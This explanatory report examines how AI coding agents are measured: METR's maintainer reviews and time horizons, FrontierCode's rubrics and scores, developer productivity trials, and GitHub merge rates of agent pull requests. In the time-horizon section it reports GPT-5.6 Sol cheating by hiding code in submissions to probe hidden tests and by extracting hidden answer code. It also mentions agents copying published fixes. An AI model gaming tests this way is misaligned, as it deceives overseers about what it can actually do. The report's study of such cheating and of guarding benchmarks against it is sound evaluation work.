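Even a clear widening of the gap between test pass rates and maintainer acceptance rates would not necessarily mean that passing patches had become less acceptable. Suppose that maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass the tests. A model that passes on 30% of issues then has a gap of 15 percentage points, and one that passes on 66% has a gap of 33.

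### A first draft against finished work

The study compares the agents' first attempts with golden patches, most of which had been through comments and revision. METR says it has not shown a limit on what agents can do, and expects that better prompting would solve many of the remaining problems. That is plausible for style and conventions, which a prompt can spell out, but less so for patches that didn't fix the issue, because the agent already had the issue when it submitted the patch.

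The results also come from a single harness and from models that have since been replaced several times. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, pointed out that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap can close quickly. On that reasoning, the models of late 2026 should have closed most of the gap. But Becker's argument assumes that the general trend also holds for what maintainers care about, and METR has too little data to show that it does. The review does not appear to have been repeated with 2026 models.

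### FrontierCode's rubrics

A review like METR's takes maintainers many hours, and they would have to repeat it for every new model. FrontierCode avoids this by collecting their judgment once. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the 150 tasks in its first version, which Lu and colleagues published in June 2026. Some tasks came from chains of pull requests and others from free-form requests. The agent gets the project's rules for tests, formatting and style, and a task description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. It has to work out the rest from the code, as a new contributor would.

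Each task has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, some of which are blockers. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, so one that only loses a tenth of the total weight for poor readability scores 90%.

The rubrics combine several kinds of check:

- **Behaviour.** The grader runs hidden tests. If the agent chose different names or wording from the reference solution, a language model can adjust the tests or the application code so that they fit together.
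- **The agent's own tests.** They must fail on the old code, because a test that passes there can't be checking the repair.
- **Scope.** The rubric can limit which files the agent changes and how many lines it adds. A language model can also check that a change stays inside a particular function.
- **Build and style.** The grader runs the project's own build and formatting commands.
- **Code quality.** A language model reads the changed lines and scores them against a question written by the maintainer.

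The adjustable tests address a fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where a working solution failed because it didn't use the function name `get_annotation`. They also carry a risk, because a model that is allowed to edit the application code could repair a mistake the agent made. The check on the agent's own tests is useful but limited. When the task is to add a new function, any test that calls it will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist yet, even if the test checks nothing important.

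Lu and colleagues worked hard to find such weaknesses. Each task's author tries to pass it with a deliberately wrong solution, then writes a valid alternative to see whether the rubric unfairly rejects it. They also write four solutions of different quality to check that the rubric gives them different scores. Cognition's own coding agent, Devin, searches for further ways to cheat.

Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, but they measured this themselves, and Pro had not yet been repaired. They don't report how often the language-model graders agree with the maintainers they stand in for, which would be more useful for judging the code-quality criteria.

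### When is a blocker fair?

The `LOG_WARNING()` task, in which Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of a long warning through the new helper, shows how much depends on what a maintainer counts as a blocker. The project is jsonschema, a C++ program, and Lu and colleagues give the request in full. The helper must add the prefix `warning:` and always print to standard error, even when the user hasn't asked for detailed output. The agent must also use the helper for every warning in the code, run the project's formatter, and add or update tests where existing ones don't cover the change.

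Reduced to a warning of two lines, the model's code looked like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

The maintainer wanted this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

`std::cerr` is the C++ name for standard error. The model may have made its choice because calling the helper again for the second line would have printed `warning:` twice. But the maintainer's version also avoids this, and it still works if the helper later changes.

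The criterion is fair in the sense that a careful engineer could have inferred it. The request was to put all warning logs behind the helper, which includes the second line of a warning. In the scikit-learn task in SWE-bench, by contrast, the agent had to guess the exact wording of a message that the issue never mentioned. A maintainer who cares about the design would be right to ask for the change before merging.

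A score of zero is harder to defend. In a real review, the maintainer would leave one comment and the agent would probably fix the lines in its next attempt, but FrontierCode gives the patch the same score as one that doesn't compile. Making the fault a blocker was also a judgment specific to this rubric, and another maintainer might have counted it as minor. Such disagreement is common: METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the code that their own projects had merged. A FrontierCode score is therefore best read as how often an agent's first draft needs no essential correction. The agent would probably produce an acceptable change eventually on more tasks than the score suggests, perhaps many more.

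### The scores of June 2026

Lu and colleagues divided the first version into nested sets. Extended contains all 150 tasks, Main the 100 hardest and Diamond the 50 hardest. They ran each model five times at each reasoning-length setting and reported its average score at its best setting. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. On Diamond, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, though GPT-5.5 used as few as a quarter of the tokens (units of text a model reads and writes) that Opus 4.8 did.

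Because the sets are nested, subtracting the scores shows how Opus 4.8 did on the easier tasks. Its 51.8% on the 150 tasks in Extended is equivalent to 77.7 full marks, and its 34.3% on the 100 tasks in Main is equivalent to 34.3. The 50 tasks that are in Extended but not in Main account for the other 43.4, a score of about 87%. The same subtraction gives about 55% for the 50 tasks in the middle. These figures are approximate, since the best setting may differ between sets, but they show that the model met the maintainers' standards on most of the easier tasks and on very few of the hardest. The 13.4% score, which got most of the attention, covers only the hardest third of the benchmark.

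FrontierCode also has a pass rate, the share of attempts that clear every blocker. It can't be lower than the score, because a failed attempt scores zero and a successful one scores at most 100%. In a post on X on 30 June, Cognition (2026) reported a score of 53.8% and a pass rate of 57.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 on Extended. If both figures come from the same runs, the attempts that cleared the blockers earned about 93% of the available marks on average, so nearly all of the lost marks came from blockers rather than minor faults of style.

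### Versions 1.1 and 2.0

The scores changed again with revisions to the benchmark. Version 1.1 gives zero to runs that unfairly took the solution from the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. In late October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder set of tasks and compared models on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
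| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The figures for version 1.1 are probably for the Main set, the one Epoch AI charts. Claude Opus 5.5's 54.6% is about 20 points higher than the 34.3% that Opus 4.8 scored on Main in June. Agents may well have improved in those few months, but some of the difference could come from the revision of the benchmark. The comparison doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest models from their companies.

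The drop from version 1.1 to 2.0 doesn't mean that the agents got worse, either. The reference solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, and tasks have 43% more blockers. Extra blockers lower scores even when an agent's work is just as good. If an agent meets any given blocker 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it clears a task with 10 blockers 0.95¹⁰ = 60% of the time and a task with 14 blockers 0.95¹⁴ = 49% of the time. Real failures tend to occur together, so the actual effect is smaller, but it still lowers scores.

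Differences between models are clearer on version 2.0. The scores of the five models in the table span about 10 points on version 1.1 and nearly 28 on version 2.0. Larger tasks and stricter criteria lower the weaker models' scores most.

Cognition gives particular weight to what it calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that nobody states but that an engineer could infer from the request and the code. For example, a request may describe a bug in one place when the same bug also exists in a parallel piece of code. The Django username issue was of this kind because the faulty pattern appeared in two classes, and an agent that repaired only one of them would fail a thoroughness criterion. Such omissions leave real faults in the software, so maintainers' taste alone can't explain the low scores on version 2.0.

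The scores are far below the 99.4% that Claude Opus 5 reached on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, how detailed their instructions are and how strictly they grade, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each difference matters. METR's experiment provides weaker evidence about recent models but a cleaner comparison, because it used both tests and maintainers to judge the same patches.

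### The missing human score

Neither the June article nor the announcement of version 2.0 reports how a human engineer scores on the same rubrics. The task authors wrote their own solutions, but they knew the criteria in advance. Cognition's researchers worked through a random sample of the tasks to check that the instructions were clear, but Lu and colleagues published no scores for the researchers.

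The omission matters because the rubrics seem stricter than projects are in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition says its checks often found edge cases that the merged code had overlooked, and that in one task an agent found a security hole in the merged code, which the company reported to the project's maintainers. Some of the original human changes would therefore probably fail the rubrics used to grade the agents.

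Claude Opus 5.5's 45.5% would be about two thirds of the human level if human contributors scored 68%, the rate at which METR's maintainers accepted golden patches, and 91% of it if they scored 50%. Both human scores are hypothetical, but no published result rules out either.

Outsiders can't easily fill the gap, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. The company also sells Devin, one of the harnesses used to run models on version 1.1, so an independent check would be worth having, and it could use the existing benchmark. Experienced contributors who had never seen the rubrics could work from the same short requests, and the same graders could score their first drafts alongside the pull requests the projects originally merged. Giving both the people and the agents one round of review comments would then show how many failures that feedback would fix.

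## Comparisons with human engineers on time and reliability

FrontierCode and SWE-Bench Pro have no human score, but METR has timed people on a separate set of software tasks and measures agents against those times. According to press accounts of its newest results, from November 2026, the best agents can do jobs that take a person about a working week. However, most of METR's timings come from people new to the code, and its usual standard is that the agent succeeds half the time. The same agents can handle only much shorter jobs when compared with someone who knows the project, or when they must succeed nearly every time.

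### How METR builds a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and reports it at success rates of 50% and 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure it was using in mid-2026:

1. Contractors attempt each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average.
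2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. If one contractor needs two hours and another needs eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own checks of the task.
3. The agent makes six independent attempts at each task, and software grades them. Reviewers then look for attempts that cheated.
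4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These values imply a β of about 0.58, and the curve then predicts success on 95% of two-minute tasks, 71% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 28% of 24-hour tasks. An agent with a five-hour horizon therefore fails some much shorter tasks and completes some much longer ones.

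The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks the agents complete, partly because they often write the code in one go and have less to look up. Only successful human attempts count towards a task's length, so the horizon includes no human success rate to compare with a model's 50%.

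### Horizons in 2026

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. That month Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

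METR could no longer measure the best models precisely. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model solves and tasks that it fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. The Decoder reported that only 5 of the 228 tasks were meant to take humans 16 hours or more. Cotra adds that METR more often had to guess how long humans would take on long tasks. METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

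METR's June 2026 time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on how METR counts the model's attempts to cheat. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

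| Treatment of attempts that cheated | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

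The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful one for someone who wants to hand over work, because an agent that extracts the expected answer hasn't done the job. But it may underestimate what the model could do without cheating. Agents on SWE-Bench Pro could have solved most of the issues for which they copied the published fix, and some of Sol's cheating may also have been unnecessary. The 270-hour figure partly measures skill at finding holes in METR's test environment.

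METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the main results: GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and lack error margins, but they fit the earlier trend. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and nine months of growth at that rate would bring the horizon to nearly 70 hours.

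The models did worse when success depended on judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble the part of a maintainer's work that tests can't check, such as deciding whether an option should exist, though neither is software repair.

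### Outsiders and maintainers

METR describes its two-hour tasks as work that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the code would often be much faster. To check this, METR had contractors fix issues in its internal code that the code's maintainers had also fixed. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

A bug that takes the maintainer 20 minutes could therefore take a contractor between 1 hour 40 minutes and 6 hours. An agent with a five-hour horizon would fail to fix many such bugs, even though it would appear to match the contractor. Similarly, work that takes a contractor a 40-hour week would take a maintainer between about two and eight hours, so the same agent's ability could be described as a week's work or as little as a morning's. The ratio comes from one organisation's code and would probably be smaller for a simple program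 that a newcomer can read in an afternoon.

OpenAI's figures from its own research work are consistent with a correction of about this size. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that the company estimated would take a person two to four hours. The 50% horizon on those tasks is therefore probably around two or three hours, or less than a tenth of a working week. If the estimates describe staff who know the systems, the difference between insiders and outsiders could account for most of the gap. That difference is unlikely to be the only cause, because the tasks are also messier than METR's.

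In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam says he thinks the gap shows a worse problem with the benchmark. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks and nine minutes for Google's. He estimates that models with the same general capability scores should have 80% horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, on METR's scale. He accepts that the choice of human could explain a gap of up to about tenfold, but not one this large.

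Part of the remaining gap may come from Naam's measure. He didn't have METR results for these models, so he inferred their horizons from a general capability index. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as written. If 15% of requests are impossible or too vague to complete, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it may manage that only on very short tasks. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests, but the size of the correction is uncertain. He is still right that a horizon measured on tidy tasks doesn't predict the length of the jobs an agent can take over inside a company.

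In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin makes the related criticism that METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and rarely punish mistakes or limit resources. He also considers METR's sample of human testers too small and too close to its own circle. METR acknowledges the limits of its tasks and has found that agents do worse on messier ones. The problem with the sample affects the horizon in hours more than the trend, because unusually slow testers would lengthen every model's horizon by a similar factor.

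### Trials of developers working with AI

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The developers chose 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI tools were allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

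The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. They spent less time writing code and searching for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting for the tool and checking its work. They accepted only 39% of Cursor's suggestions, and many of those needed changes.

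These conditions made it hard for the tools to help. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code, and had strict standards that nobody had fully written down. The developers also knew the code so well that AI could save them little time, and it slowed them less on less familiar tasks. Inexperience with Cursor, which critics blamed, can't easily explain the whole slowdown. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, but they didn't get noticeably faster during the trial.

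The trial's result is out of date because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far behind current models. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The 57 developers, 10 of whom came from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

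METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

A trial can miss large time savings if developers hold back the tasks where AI would help most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the trial will show no saving. METR's data show a milder form of this pattern. Time savings were about 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, compared with about 5% on the rest.

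Lower pay may also have discouraged developers from taking part, since METR paid $50 an hour instead of the earlier $150. Some developers ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

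Developers' own estimates don't solve the problem, because the first trial showed that developers can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called these estimates very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into them.

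A trial of this kind, even a perfect one, compares a person using an AI tool with the same person working without it, which is not what the time horizon measures. A change in the person's speed doesn't prove whether the agent could have done the work alone. A maintainer may lose time checking a correct patch, and a large speedup may have depended on the human choosing the approach and catching the agent's mistakes.

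### People and agents on the same project

METR has set up something close to a direct contest between AI agents and people, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared what agents and people achieve in the speedrun for the same money.

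METR interviewed two of the most active volunteers and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort each step took. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six models the record-holding code from March 2026 and budgeted up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs.

The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation. GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR calls the budget at which a human and an agent would achieve the same result the "expenditure horizon". The agent is the cheaper choice below it, and the human is cheaper above it. The six horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At $2,500 per 1%, people would achieve a gain of about 1.3% for $3,300, so larger budgets added little even for the best agent.

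The human figure is uncertain because it rests on two interviews and a model's rough estimates. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents, because the volunteers made many of their gains when the code was slower and easier to improve, while the agents started from code that people had already optimised for almost two years. But the result matches METR's earlier tests, in which agents were often faster than people on simple tasks with small budgets and fell behind as tasks got harder and budgets grew.

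The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original. He praised one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5. A contributor with that record would be useful to most projects but wouldn't help set their direction. Unlike most issue trackers, the speedrun has a single goal that anyone can measure. METR's four timed repairs of SWE-bench issues come closer to ordinary work but are too few to rank agents against engineers.

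### Success on every attempt

An engineer who fixes a routine bug today will almost certainly be able to fix a similar one tomorrow. An average score doesn't show whether an agent has this kind of reliability, which means success on every one of several attempts. If an agent has an 80% chance on each of five tasks, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of completing all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

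or about one in three. To have an 80% chance of completing all five, it would need about 96% on each. On 20 such tasks, an agent with 80% per task would get through without a failure about 1% of the time.

In practice, an agent's failures are concentrated on certain tasks rather than independent. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, for an average success rate of about 50%. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed five times out of five on only 3% of tasks, but it did so on at least a third.

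In the January 2026 SWE-rebench results, Claude Code resolved 52.9% of issues on average and 70.8% at least once in five attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 98%, so repeated attempts helped much less than the average score suggests. Running the same agent again mostly helps with issues it solves on some attempts but not others, and only if someone can tell which attempt was right.

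The chance of completing five different tasks also depends on how failures are related. Suppose an agent always succeeds in four out of five projects and always fails in the fifth, perhaps because it can't build the software there. If all five tasks come from one project chosen at random, the agent completes all of them 80% of the time. If each task comes from a project chosen separately at random, the figure is again 33%. An operator who knows which projects the agent can handle can exceed both figures by using it only on those.

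Tasks that build on one another can be worse than independent ones, because an unnoticed mistake in the first makes the later ones harder. But an agent that runs the tests after each step can find and repair mistakes, so a long job doesn't have to fail at its first error.

OpenAI's internal figures suggest that length alone explains only part of why agents fail on long jobs.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
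|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If a job were a chain of independent steps with a constant risk of failure, doubling its length would square the chance of success. The October figure would then fall from 46% to about 21%, and the March figure from 23% to about 5%. Both fell much less, probably because jobs of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

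This variation also explains why a model's 80% horizon can be so much shorter than its 50% horizon. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long, or 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The measured figure was 27 minutes, less than a tenth of the model's 50% horizon and no better than that of older models. Claude Mythos Preview later reached about four hours at 80%. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so higher reliability seems to be lagging but still improving.

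Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliable performance can't be inferred from a 50% success rate, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. He is right about the missing data, but a 50% horizon does contain some information about reliability, because a model that succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks generally succeeds more often on shorter ones. A 50% success rate can also be enough when a failure is obvious and does little harm. An operator who can discard a patch that fails its tests may be happy with that rate, but one who merges patches without review needs a much higher one.

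METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, and because a few broken tasks could decide the result. Extending the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which is hard to believe of a model that can work through a five-hour job. The curve is probably inaccurate at that extreme because a few flawed or unusual tasks can lower the success rate for short jobs. The time horizon is therefore least reliable as a measure at the high success rates that matter most for unattended work.

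## What happens to agents' pull requests on GitHub

Developers have let agents open pull requests in ordinary GitHub projects since late 2024, and GitHub's public records show which ones the projects merged and what later happened to the code. Projects merge most of the agents' pull requests, though usually less often than human ones in the same project. In 2025, merged agent changes also needed repair within a month somewhat more often than human changes. These differences are small enough that using a different comparison group can reverse them.

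### How researchers identify agents' work

Most studies draw on AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan compiled from public GitHub records. According to Dautovi and Wu's *VeeReview* (2026), it contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 repositories. Researchers mostly use a smaller, more detailed subset of 33,596 pull requests from late December 2024 to the end of July 2025, in 2,807 repositories that more than 100 users had starred (bookmarked). *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), by Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, reports that Codex opened 21,799 of these and Claude Code only 459. Findings about agents in this subset therefore mostly describe Codex as it worked in 2025.

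Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, so their work is easy to recognise. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them, as Russo explains in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). Researchers find these pull requests by a signature the agent leaves in them, and a pull request without one looks like the developer's own.

Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, searched for the agents that this method misses. They collected pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that change infrastructure code, the files from which tools such as Terraform set up servers, networks and access rights. They sorted 349,156 of them in three steps:

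1. If an agent's account opened the pull request, or the pull request carries an agent's signature, they counted it as disclosed agent work.
2. Otherwise they searched every commit (a saved step in the change) for traces, such as a line that names an agent as co-author. They counted pull requests with such traces as undisclosed agent work.
3. From the rest, they set aside the work of automation bots, simple programs that mostly update version numbers, and counted what remained as human.

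The study found 10,779 disclosed and 27,842 undisclosed agent pull requests, so a search for disclosed ones alone would have missed 72% of the total. It would also have left the undisclosed agents and the bots in the human group, lowering that group's merge rate from 78.9% to about 71%, mainly because projects merge only 51.8% of the bots' updates. Disclosed agents, with a merge rate of 76.3%, would then have appeared to beat people by more than five points instead of trailing them by nearly three.

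Some agents leave no trace even in the commits, so the true number of agent pull requests is higher still, and the human group contains some agent work. This tends to shrink the measured difference between the two groups. If projects merge 80% of human pull requests and 70% of agents', and one in five pull requests in the "human" group came from an agent, that group's merge rate would be 78%, and the measured gap would be eight points instead of ten.

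### How often projects merge them

Merge rates vary widely by agent and by sample. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares the detailed part of AIDev with 4,027 human pull requests from the same months. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a narrower set of 1,262 fixes for slow or wasteful code that the same five agents and Google's Jules had proposed by October 2025.

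| Author | Account that opens the pull request | Merged, all tasks (Kraishan) | Merged, performance fixes (Qi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | The developer's | 83% | 73% |
| Cursor | The developer's | 65% | 42% |
| Claude Code | The developer's | 59% | 73% |
| Devin | Its own | 54% | 30% |
| Copilot | Its own | 43% | 50% |
| Human | The developer's | 76% | – |

Across all tasks, projects merged 71% of the five agents' combined pull requests, not far below the 76% for humans. Without Codex, the agents' figure is 51%. The column for all tasks counts pull requests still open as unmerged, while the column for performance fixes excludes them.

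Codex's high merge rate is weak evidence of greater skill, because the person who runs Codex usually also decides whether to merge its work. Among merged performance fixes by Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the developer who ran the agent had also merged the fix in 81% to 95% of cases. Someone else merged Copilot's and Devin's fixes in every case where we know who merged them. Across the detailed part of AIDev, Yoshioka and colleagues found that the submitter had merged 77.5% of the merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of the merged human ones.

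Such a merge can be very quick. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that draws sound waves, merged a 19-line Codex fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was supposed to save the sound's frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it. It is recorded as an accepted performance fix, but Qi and colleagues noticed that the new code never saves the copy of the audio it checks against, so it recomputes the data every time for decoded audio.

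An agent's history with a project also matters. Projects accepted 70% of performance fixes from agents with a long record of earlier merges there, but only 31% to 37% from agents with little or no record. They accepted only 3 of 48 fixes from accounts with no recognised connection to the project. Qi and colleagues detected no effect from the kind of inefficiency, or from the tests or measurements that came with a fix. However, deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones, and this difference held within the same agent and the same repository. Maintainers may prefer fixes that rewrite existing code to fixes that add more of it.

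### Why projects turn them down

Projects seldom give a reason. In 61% of the 480 rejected performance fixes, Qi and colleagues found none. The commonest stated reasons were:

- inactivity (9%), nearly always a message from Devin, which closes its own pull requests after a week without activity;
- a regression or an incorrect change (8%);
- a design the project didn't want (6%);
- doubt that the change made anything faster (6%);
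- another change that had replaced it (5%).

Other studies list similar reasons for rejection. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises one in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. In another, on Claude Code, most of the stated reasons concerned the project's circumstances. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an inspection by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Rejection is therefore a poor measure of whether the code was faulty.

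Still, many of the unexplained rejections may have been deserved. Qi and colleagues tested 23 rejected performance fixes whose descriptions reported a measured improvement. Six achieved at least half of the claimed gain, four achieved less, and 13 achieved none of it. One fix made a 1,000-row query 80 times slower. The test was only a pilot, with three runs per version, and the agent that ran it had to build its own small workload for 16 of the fixes.

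Comparing raw merge rates probably overstates how well agents do relative to humans, because some human pull requests were never meant to be merged. In the infrastructure study, Barrak and colleagues estimate that this was true of 28.7% of the human pull requests that closed unmerged, for example because people had opened them only to try something. The figure was 3.4% for undisclosed agent pull requests and 0.6% for disclosed ones. Excluding these pull requests would raise the human merge rate from 79% to roughly 84% and barely change the agents' rates. The correction is rough, because the 28.7% estimate has an interval from 14.5% to 42.9%.

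### Comparing within the same project

In the infrastructure study, whether agents' pull requests are merged more or less often than people's depends on whether the comparison controls for project. The figures below are percentage-point differences from the human merge rate.

| Author | Merge rate | All projects together | Adjusted for size, tool and month | Also within the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
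| Undisclosed agent | 87.4% | +8.5 | +6.2 | −4.0 |
| Disclosed agent | 76.3% | −2.6 | −4.2 | −10.4 |

Developers tend to use undisclosed agents in projects with high merge rates. Repositories with undisclosed agent work merge 86.2% of human pull requests, compared with 75.6% in other repositories. The undisclosed agents' merge rate is 8.5 percentage points higher than the rate for all human pull requests, but only 1.2 points higher than the rate for human pull requests in the repositories where these agents are used. When each agent pull request is compared with human ones in its own repository, the agents' merge rate is lower.

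Agents can trail humans in each project and still lead overall, as a made-up example shows. An easygoing project merges 90% of human pull requests and 86% of agents', and a strict project merges 70% and 66%. Agents trail by four points in both. Suppose agents send 90 of their 100 pull requests to the easygoing project, while humans send 50 to each. The projects then merge 84 of the agents' pull requests and 80 of the humans', so agents lead by four points overall.

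The type of change doesn't explain the remaining gap. Barrak and colleagues repeated the comparison on a screened sample, with at most 50 pull requests per repository from each group, and found deficits of 2.1 points for undisclosed agents and 8.4 points for disclosed agents. Neither deficit changed when they adjusted for the type of change. The undisclosed agents' deficit came mostly from version upgrades, documentation and tests, and many of the refused upgrades had gone stale or been replaced by a newer version.

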